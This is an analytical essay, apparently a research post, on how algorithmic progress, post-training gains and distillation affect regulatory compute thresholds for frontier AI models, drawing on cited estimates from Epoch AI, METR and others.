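Training data has improved. OpenWebText, a 2019 collection, held about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, UltraFineWeb was drawing on scrapes of the whole internet and using a trained classifier to pick out the text that would improve a model most.

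Patel and Han give two reasons why the split may not hold for frontier models, which use up to ten million times as much compute. The quality of the training text matters a great deal for a small model because it has little capacity. A large model can absorb messier text, and a developer who filters hard would run short and have to train on the same text many times, which works worse than using more text of lower average quality. Model improvements probably matter more at scale than the 3.7 suggests. Much of the research on models has gone into making large runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP does not measure that benefit.

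Their experiment also leaves out synthetic data, post-training and whatever the leading companies keep secret. It is good evidence that a developer can gain a lot from data alone, with no change in compute, but weak evidence about how fast a threshold at 10^26 FLOP goes out of date.

### Gains that appear only in large runs

Many improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they do little in a small run and more in a large one. In an example with made-up numbers from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 FLOP and fourfold in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

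Under the scaling law, a new design's compute advantage can grow with scale. The gap between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss shrinks as C^(−η), where C is compute. If an old design has exponent η₁ and a new one has a larger exponent η₂, the ratio of the old design's compute to the new design's at equal loss grows in proportion to C^(1 − η₁/η₂), where C is the old design's compute. With invented exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, this ratio grows as C^0.2, so it rises about 1.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute and about 16-fold over a millionfold increase.

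Ho's 2024 study implied that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for that gain by testing the main innovations one at a time on small models. The innovations they tested explained less than a factor of ten. Including others from the literature, the total was still below 100. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual results predicted a 21.7× improvement, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9× as efficient as the baseline.

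They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extended the two curves to about 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the transformer's advantage grew to 352×. They multiplied this by 3.7 for the move to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data, and by 2.6 for improvements that work equally well at all scales, for a total of about 3,360×.

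The estimate is a long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues say the exact multipliers are sensitive to the LSTM's exponent. It also leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could come from better data, better tokenizers or error. But they directly measured the basic result, that the gap widened as the target got harder.

Algorithmic progress yields larger efficiency gains at larger scales of compute, so small experiments understate progress at the frontier. This may be one reason Patel and Han's rate is so low. Small developers also gain less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have become only about 20 times as efficient in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law. A low ceiling on compute, such as the one in MIRI's treaty, would therefore go out of date more slowly than a threshold at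 10^26 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute might slow algorithmic progress.

The decay table also overstates how fast the compute requirement falls if new methods help less in smaller runs. A method that cuts the compute for some capability from 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP has to work at the smaller scale, where its advantage would be weaker. The two-year figures are the least certain because they assume the same reduction again at a still smaller scale. Ho and colleagues recognised this problem but lacked the data to test it, so their 6× assumes that progress is the same at every scale.

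Trial runs may fail to reveal an important improvement. If a method looks modest or even harmful in a small test, the developer learns its real value only after a large run. Much of the lead time that pretraining loss provides comes from forecasts based on trial runs, and those forecasts would underestimate the improvement in the cases where a surprise mattered most.

The multiplier a company reports also depends on the scale at which it measures. Davidson guesses that companies roughly compare the compute used for a new model with what the old methods would have needed to match it. Suppose a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, the gain is a little over threefold. But if the company ran the new methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the old methods might need just 2.5 × 10^25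 to match the result, a gain of 2.5-fold. The second number is the right one for Davidson's question, which is whether AI could rapidly improve itself with no additional compute. Neither number is quite right for a FLOP threshold, which depends on how little compute the new methods need to match the *old* model. That gain has to be measured below 10^25 FLOP, where it would be smaller still.

Davidson thinks the bias is small for companies that repeat the calculation every few months, but it could be large for outsiders who compare models many years apart. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the estimate depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not when measured against ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays at twofold.

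### Faster research at Anthropic

All these rates describe a period when people did most of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI had begun to speed up that research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

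The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of it.

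If growth in training compute did not speed up, the compute needed for a given capability must be falling much faster than before. Effective compute combines training compute with gains from better methods, so if it grows twice as fast as before while training compute grows at its old rate, the gains from better methods must grow more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, makes this argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) and estimates that these gains are growing at 2.5 to 3 times the old rate.

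Epoch puts the growth in compute for leading training runs at 4.2× a year, and Ho and colleagues put the gain from better methods at 6×. Together they made effective compute grow about 25-fold a year. If capability advanced twice as fast, effective compute would grow by the square of that, about 635-fold a year. Dividing by the 4.2× growth in training compute leaves a gain from methods of about 150× a year. A threshold set at 10^26 would then be ten times too high after five and a half months instead of 15. If capability advanced 1.4 times as fast, METR's lower figure, the gain from methods would be about 22× a year and the threshold would be ten times too high after nine months.

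I would not put much weight on the figure of 150. It would mean that Anthropic could now match its best model of a year ago with less than a hundredth of the compute, and nobody has published evidence of that. The calculation relies on a benchmark index being accurate, although METR notes that its benchmarks are close to saturation, and Anthropic's compute may not have grown at the average rate. But it does show how a modest increase in the pace of research sharply shortens the time a FLOP threshold stays useful. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times as fast in 2026, which also suggests that the older rates are out of date.

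There is a dispute over how much of this acceleration AI caused. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Counting that extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. This does not change how fast training compute requirements fall, but it suggests regulators could slow the fall by restricting research compute.

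### Whether effective compute solves the problem

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that if better methods make a FLOP threshold out of date, regulators could set it in effective FLOP instead, and it would not need to change.

The arithmetic works, but it needs a multiplier that outsiders cannot see. If a regulator learns that a company trained a model with 10^25 FLOP two years after the reference date, the run counts as 3.6 × 10^26 effective FLOP at 6× a year. Over Ho and colleagues' full range, it counts as between 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^28. The regulator could not tell from this whether the model was above or below a threshold of 10^26 effective FLOP.

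Companies also have good reason to keep the number secret, since competitors could use it to judge how much they would gain by copying them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress, saying it could speed up other developers. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at released models could have concluded there was one jump in capability and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration became clear when METR added unreleased models to the chart.

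*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just under two and described a higher true figure as plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

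An auditor with the access that METR had could narrow the range a good deal, and could give the multiplier to a regulator without publishing it. The regulator would have to specify the reference method, the scale of the test and the benchmark, since a company could otherwise choose the ones that made its progress look slowest. Davidson proposes that companies publish how their new methods perform at last year's compute, which would supply part of this information. However, METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure.

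A simpler option is to lower the threshold on a fixed schedule, say by a factor of six each year. After two years, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 2.8 × 10^24, and Llama 3.1 405B's training compute would be more than 13 times the threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability actually fell by a factor of three each year, the threshold would by then be four times too low and would burden developers of harmless models. If it fell by a factor of 20, the threshold would be eleven times too high, and a dangerous model could fall below it. Regulators would have to choose the schedule in advance, based on a trend that seems to have changed within the past year.

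## How much capability is added after pretraining

Developers keep improving models long after pretraining. They train the models further with reinforcement learning, connect them to tools and agent software, or let them compute for longer on each answer. A count of training FLOP includes only some of this work, so even a compute threshold that is lowered on the right schedule can fail to account for capability added after pretraining.

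### What each improvement adds to the count

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Generating a token takes about 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter, and training on it takes about 6 more. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters makes 16 attempts at each of ten million tasks and generates 10,000 tokens per attempt. These invented figures come to 1.6 trillion tokens, or 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Pretraining the same model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Reinforcement learning on this scale would add about a tenth to the total, and a rule that covers only pretraining would leave that out.

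Developers can also move work between stages. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that companies facing a cap on pretraining might even put some ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement-learning stage.

Agent software runs the model in a loop. It supplies files and web pages, carries out the commands the model writes, and returns the results so the model can correct its mistakes. Given a command line, a model that might otherwise only describe an attack on a server can run the attack, read the error message and try again. The software doesn't change the model's parameters, so it doesn't add to training compute. Only training the model to use tools well adds FLOP, as part of reinforcement learning.

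Users can also spend more compute on each question. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, distinguish reasoning at greater length from producing many answers in parallel and selecting among them. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that succeeds at a task on 5% of attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. If each attempt took 100,000 tokens, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would use about 4 × 10^18 FLOP for all 50. That is roughly a ten-millionth of its training compute, and counts of training compute don't include it.

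Repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which one worked. This is easy to check for a software exploit, but a biological protocol may need weeks of laboratory work. Returns also diminish. In Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' theory, as in many experiments, accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain requires multiplying total compute by the same factor. But step-by-step reasoning can also bring out an ability on tasks where larger models had stopped improving, and a forecast based only on the trend across model sizes would miss this progress.

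### Models with equal pretraining loss

Kaplan's post of December 2026 contains the clearest evidence of how much these additions matter. He compared models' pretraining loss with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the index uses Epoch AI's method and adds Anthropic's own benchmarks. The table shows his figures beside Epoch's public scores, with confidence intervals in brackets. Loss figures can be compared only between models from the same company.

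| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 (129.0–139.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) |

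According to a third-party profile of Epoch AI, the two indices are not directly comparable because few benchmarks link the internal data to the public data. The two indices still rank these models in the same order, so the pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of tests. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic tested Claude models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's models at public ones. This difference affects comparisons between the two companies' models much more than comparisons within one company's line.

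GPT-4o, o1 and o3 show that finished models with almost the same loss can differ by 22 points. Their similar losses suggest, but don't prove, that OpenAI built all three on the same or very similar base models. The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning alone, because o1 and o3 also reason at length before answering and GPT-4o does not. The two effects are hard to separate because reinforcement learning makes the long reasoning productive.

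GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less, so ranking the two by loss gives the wrong order. GPT-4.5's better pretraining still seems to have helped, since it scored ten points above GPT-4o. That comparison is fairer because neither model had gone through large-scale reasoning training. GPT-4.5 might well have beaten o3 if it had received the same reinforcement learning, but the table doesn't include that combination. Faisal reports that Kaplan interprets a model's loss as setting a minimum for its capability but no maximum.

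Neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor 3.6 Sonnet had an extended reasoning mode, so the 2.9-point gain between them on Epoch's index probably reflects post-training alone, though a gain that small could be noise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch tested with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning, added 7.6 more points. Most of the gain at equal loss therefore came with the move to long reasoning.

Between Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in August, loss barely changed, from 0.250 to 0.248, while the score on Anthropic's index rose 4.7 points, from 169.9 to 174.6. The next version, Fable 5.2, had a much lower loss of 0.237 but gained almost the same amount, 4.8 points.

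### Gains expressed as training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023), published before reasoning models existed, measures such gains in terms of training compute. It defines the "compute-equivalent gain" of an improvement as the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same benefit without it. The paper surveys techniques such as tools, better prompts, agent software and methods for choosing among several answers. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, though each figure applied to a particular benchmark.

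For reasoning models, the formula that Ho and colleagues published in 2025 can roughly convert a capability gain into an equivalent increase in training compute. With their mean k of 0.168 and about 25 index points per unit of capability, a gain of P points is equivalent to multiplying training compute by exp(P / 4.2).

| Gain at nearly equal loss | Using Anthropic's scores | Using Epoch's scores |
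|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | 40× | 28× |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 190× | 80× |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | 12× | 16× |

These multiples are uncertain, especially the large ones. The 190× could be anywhere from 80× to 1,500× over the range of k that Ho and colleagues found in Meta's models. The multiples also include the extra compute that reasoning models use on each answer, so they don't measure the efficiency of reinforcement learning alone.

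Even so, the smallest figure in the table is larger than the tenfold margin that Heim and Koessler suggested for later improvements. For GPT-4o, a tenfold margin would have been exceeded by the time o1 came out, seven months after GPT-4o. A margin of 190 would have put the threshold for a 10^26 FLOP model at about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, below Chinchilla's training compute.

### Why progress sped up in 2024 and 2025

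Overall progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's measure of task length sped up by 40% that October. Another Epoch AI analysis found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

The dates don't quite fit, because the April break came five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. But scores from that period are imprecise (GPT-4 Turbo, released in April 2024, has an interval of 116.7 to 129.5), so the break could easily have come several months earlier or later.

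Epoch AI looked for the acceleration on four measures and found it on three. The exception was WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If better base models had caused most of the acceleration, they should have helped on WeirdML too. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

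Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, and METR attributed about 80% of that acceleration to AI helping with the research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled a year or so later, so the industry as a whole did not become four times as fast. The two companies may have sped up at different times because they reached large-scale reasoning training at different times.

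Epoch's public scores support this timing. Anthropic's best score rose at about 5 points a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.1 in August, then at about 20 points a year until Opus 4.5 in November. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already a reasoning model, so the explanation holds only if Anthropic did not substantially expand its reasoning training until later that year.

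The case for AI-assisted research rests partly on researchers' output. In a July 2026 argument in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. He calculates that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone more than double an individual researcher's output. METR also saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not, though it could publish little of it.

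dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, prefers a mixture. On this view, Anthropic's scores jumped when it introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, and then rose at a moderately faster pace as the company used those models internally. A version of METR's chart with a jump and a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matches the data quite well.

The three explanations lead to different forecasts. If reasoning training caused Anthropic's acceleration, other companies could expect a similar doubling when they scale up reasoning training, and the pace might then stay constant. If AI-assisted research caused it, each better model could speed up work on the next. Of the three, a FLOP count could reliably detect only a larger model family.

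### METR's explanation for the mismatch

METR suggested in a December 5 note that differences in how well models use extra output tokens might be one reason why OpenAI's loss sped up in 2026 but its capability scores did not. As Techkoll reports, the ECI and METR's own index let models use output tokens flexibly, so a better base model and better use of tokens can each raise a score.

The OpenAI models in the table fit this well. From GPT-4o to o3, they got much better at using tokens while loss stayed almost flat. GPT-4.5 had a better base model but made little use of extra tokens, and it scored between GPT-4o and o3.

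The hypothesis fits 2026 less well. Loss fell faster while capability scores kept rising at the same pace, which would require progress in using tokens to have slowed at about the same time. That would be a coincidence unless the two changes are linked, for example because OpenAI moved compute and staff from reinforcement learning back to pretraining. Researchers could test the hypothesis by giving models from 2023 to 2026 the same small allowance of output tokens on every question. If METR's researchers are right, scores should then rise faster from early 2026, as the loss data suggest.

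If base models have improved faster than developers' ability to get results from them, some of the gains from pretraining in 2026 have yet to show up in any capability score. This is worrying because more reinforcement learning could then bring them out quickly, without another pretraining run.

### Dangerous capability after release

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that frontier AI laws largely assume models become more capable through larger pretraining runs, while companies are turning to reasoning at the time of use. This means a model can cross a dangerous-capability threshold months after it was trained and tested. The company may give it more reinforcement learning, or a customer may connect it to better agent software, and neither would set off a compute trigger tied to pretraining.

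A company that runs the model on its own servers can still repeat its safety tests after each update, watch how customers use the model, and withdraw it if necessary. The company's main risk is waiting too long to retest, since the gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet took only eight months.

Once a model's weights are public, nobody can withdraw it, and anyone with enough skill and hardware can improve it. DeepSeek published the base model behind DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and built three later models on it. Epoch scores the March 2025 version of V3 at 136.5, the first R1 reasoning model at 139.3 and the May 2025 version of R1 at 141.7. The uncertainty intervals overlap, but the gain of about five points is equivalent to roughly 3.5 times the training compute. DeepSeek did this work itself, but others could have done similar work with the same weights.

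Ivanov's figure for open-weight models, a gain of 6.9 points a year at equal pretraining loss, gives a rough idea of the pace. If outsiders could apply each year's new methods to an old base model just as successfully, a model released five points short of a dangerous level would reach it in about nine months. Most outsiders would be slower because they lack a large developer's training environments and compute, but one capable group would be enough to get the model to that level.

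Testers can allow for some of this added capability by fine-tuning a model, giving it the best available tools and letting it reason at length before anyone releases its weights. They can't test it with methods that nobody has invented yet, so they also need a margin below the dangerous level. That margin depends on how long people will keep using the model. At Ivanov's rate, it is about 7 capability points for one year and 14 for two. At Ho and colleagues' mean k, 14 points is equivalent to about 28 times the training compute. The margin would have to be wider if post-training methods improved faster than they have so far.

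## Whether distillation hides the first crossing or only speeds the spread

Distillation can transfer much of a strong model's ability to a model trained with far less compute. Suppose a company trains a dangerous model with 10^26 FLOP, and a rival uses its outputs to train a nearly as capable model with 10^25 FLOP. A threshold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP would catch the company's model and miss the rival's. Missing the rival's model is a serious failure if the threshold is meant to catch every dangerous model, but not if it is meant to detect the first one.

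### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to give a high probability to the one token that actually came next. In the classic form of distillation, the developer runs a finished model, the teacher, over the same text and records the probability it gives to every token in its vocabulary. The developer then trains a smaller model, the student, to match the whole list by minimising

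L = −Σ p(v) × ln q(v)

The sum runs over every token v, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. A web page has only one continuation of "the patient had a high", perhaps "fever". A teacher might give 60% to "fever", 25% to "temperature" and 3% to "pulse", so the student learns from one sentence what it would otherwise need many to learn.

The other form needs only the teacher's written answers, not its probabilities. The developer sends the teacher a large number of questions and trains the student on the answers like any other text. Anyone who can buy access to a model can do this, and it doesn't take much text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes around 4 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on almost four thousand times as many.

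### Whose compute to count

Epoch AI distinguishes between the compute a developer uses to train the student, to train the teacher, and to generate the teacher's outputs. Current policies typically count only the compute used to train the student.

An early example is DistilBERT, a small version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train. Training a student with n parameters on D tokens takes about 6nD FLOP. Running a teacher with N parameters over the same tokens requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2ND FLOP. Producing the teacher's outputs therefore takes about N / 3n times as much compute as training the student, or 0.56 times as much for DistilBERT. If BERT's training counts as 100 units, DistilBERT's took 3 units, or about 4.7 including the teacher's outputs and about 105 including the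 teacher's training as well.

The gap between the first two counts widens as the teacher gets bigger. With a teacher 30 times the student's size, generating the outputs takes ten times as much compute as training the student, so a student trained with 10^24 FLOP would count as 1.1 × 10^25 and pass the EU's threshold. Generating written answers takes less compute because there are fewer of them. Generating 4 billion tokens with DeepSeek-R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and training a 32-billion-parameter student on them takes about 8 × 10^20. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

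Counting the teacher's training gives the best idea of what a student might be able to do, but it makes a poor legal rule. Every student of Llama 3.1 405B would start at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, even one small enough for a phone. Counting only the compute used to train the student and generate the teacher's outputs is closer to the EU's approach, which includes the generation of synthetic data. Epoch AI estimates that synthetic data took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4. But when a developer buys answers from a rival, they are generated on the rival's chips, so the developer doesn't know how much compute they took, and a cloud company that counts the developer's chips will miss it.

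### Why the teacher should come first

Distillation passes on an ability that already exists. If a student model learned to write working exploits from a teacher's answers, the teacher could already write them, and it had been trained with more compute. The first crossing therefore happened at the teacher's level of compute, and a warning based on that level would have come in time.

Epoch AI makes a similar argument about competition. In its newsletter, it concludes that training on the leaders' outputs mainly helps companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute catch up. To overtake them, these companies would have to find better methods faster than the leaders do. In its article on compute policy, Epoch AI also expects new frontier abilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute.

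Published comparisons of students with their teachers fit this. DeepSeek trained several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, and Epoch AI compares their scores on two mathematics tests (AIME is a competition for American school students) and on the science questions of GPQA:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
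| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Every student did worse than R1 on every test, and the smaller ones fell further behind, especially on the harder tests. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

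The record of which models have led supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI finds that American companies have developed every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and never by less than four.

### Where the argument can fail

The argument assumes that someone outside the company knows about the teacher. Companies sometimes train a very large model, use it to teach smaller ones and release only those. Meta trained its mid-sized and small Llama 4 models with the help of a larger one called Behemoth, and later reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth's release. Anthropic also has internal models stronger than any it has released. Edwards and Emberson (2026) warn in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that unreleased models like these make the true gap between closed and open models larger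 than public scores suggest.

A compute trigger works better than tests of released models when the teacher is hidden, because a company can be required to report a large run whether or not it plans a release. But a hidden teacher still distorts later forecasts. If outsiders see a dangerous student trained with 10^25 FLOP and don't know about its teacher, they will conclude that 10^25 FLOP is enough to produce the ability from scratch and set the next threshold too low.

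Reinforcement learning is a more direct exception, because the student learns from its own successes as well as its teacher's answers. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, to reason without a teacher. According to Epoch AI, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining. A developer could use distillation to get close to the frontier with little compute and then use reinforcement learning to go past it.

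Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of only eight points on its index since January 2026, while the move from GPT-4o to o1 added about 14 points. A follower that made an advance of that size first, and kept it secret, could take the lead with much less compute than the previous leader had used. But the leaders can also run reinforcement learning, with more compute and better base models, and one of them, OpenAI, released the first reasoning models. It is more plausible that a follower would get ahead in a narrow skill. A small group that trained a model only to break into computer systems might surpass the teacher model if the teacher's developer had put little effort into that skill or had deliberately held it back.

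Moonshot's Kimi-K3 is weak evidence about what distillation can do. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI allege that Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained the model partly on data from Claude Fable 5. If the allegation is true, the student beat its teacher on 12 of 35 benchmarks, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), though Moonshot chose and published those benchmarks. But Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot announced Kimi-K3 on July 16, so Moonshot had less than seven weeks to use the data. That is too short to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so most of Kimi-K3's ability must have come from elsewhere.

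A student could also combine the strengths of several teachers. One teacher might be good at finding software flaws and another at carrying out long plans, and a student that learned both skills could run an attack that neither teacher could complete. Companies' models differ in their strengths, as the gap between Astra's mathematics and software scores showed. The three agencies allege that Moonshot drew on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and that Chinese companies try to take the best abilities of each American model. They don't report that any student surpassed all its teachers. If one did, the student would be the first to cross the threshold, and the teachers' training compute would not have predicted it.

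The last exception is a chain, in which each model learns partly from the one before and then improves on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, and that the threshold for dangerous capability is five index points higher. By the conversion used earlier, scaling up the same recipe would take about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP to reach that threshold. Instead, the company trains a series of successors with 2 × 10^25 FLOP each. Each successor loses three points in distillation and gains five from reinforcement learning, so it ends up two points ahead of its teacher. The third successor is six points above the original model, which puts it past the threshold with a recorded compute of only 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The whole chain, including the original model, took 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, but no rule adds up compute across generations.

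Companies already have the parts of such a chain. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), frontier developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Epoch AI reports that Moonshot had models write entire training environments for Kimi K2, including the tasks and the scoring rules. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a chain from ordinary algorithmic progress, since both appear as more capability from less compute. Anthropic's use of less than 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 models is consistent with either explanation.

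Distillation by rivals poses little threat to compute-based warning of a first crossing, because rivals have stayed months behind. A leading company that uses each model to train the next is a larger threat, and is also the most likely to reach a dangerous capability first. Including the compute used to train earlier teacher models would help, but only the company knows which models it used to train others.

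### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held another 28.8 million between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare, a national security law publication. The three agencies' advisory followed on September 8 and named six Chinese companies. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot at the end of that month.

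At 140 tokens per exchange, the Alibaba campaign alone would have supplied the 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks are enough to distil a model like R1, and answers to programming questions are usually much longer than that. Anthropic argued in its letter that the campaign would help China match the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview sooner.

Parts of the official account are unreliable. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and R1 soon afterwards. The three American models could at most have contributed to later versions, so either the list or the dates must be wrong.

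*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate but objects to rivals using it on Claude without permission. The student's FLOP count is equally low with or without permission, so permission makes no difference to a compute threshold.

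EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures measures how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy. Epoch AI's more modest guess is that it can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Epoch AI is cautious because abilities get much harder to distil as the student model gets smaller, students may be tuned to particular benchmarks, leading developers can withhold their best models, and a company that wants broad reasoning ability will still need its own reinforcement learning.

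Epoch AI's figures allow a rough check. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148.2 on the index, with an estimated training compute of 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-5 scores 150.0, with a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 11 times as much. The difference in score accounts for a factor of 1.5, and six months of algorithmic progress at Ho and colleagues' sixfold annual rate accounts for another factor of about 2.3. The remaining factor of about three could come from distillation, other good work at Moonshot, or an error in the GPT-5 estimate. The true effect of distillation may be larger, because the sixfold rate already includes some gains from training on other models' outputs.

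### How soon others catch up

Distillation undermines forecasts of how a dangerous ability spreads much more than forecasts of when it first appears. A compute-based forecast of spread estimates when others will be able to afford the same training run. At the rate of price decline that Heim and Koessler cite, a tenfold drop takes between six and seven years. But a developer that trains its model on the leader's outputs doesn't need to repeat the run.

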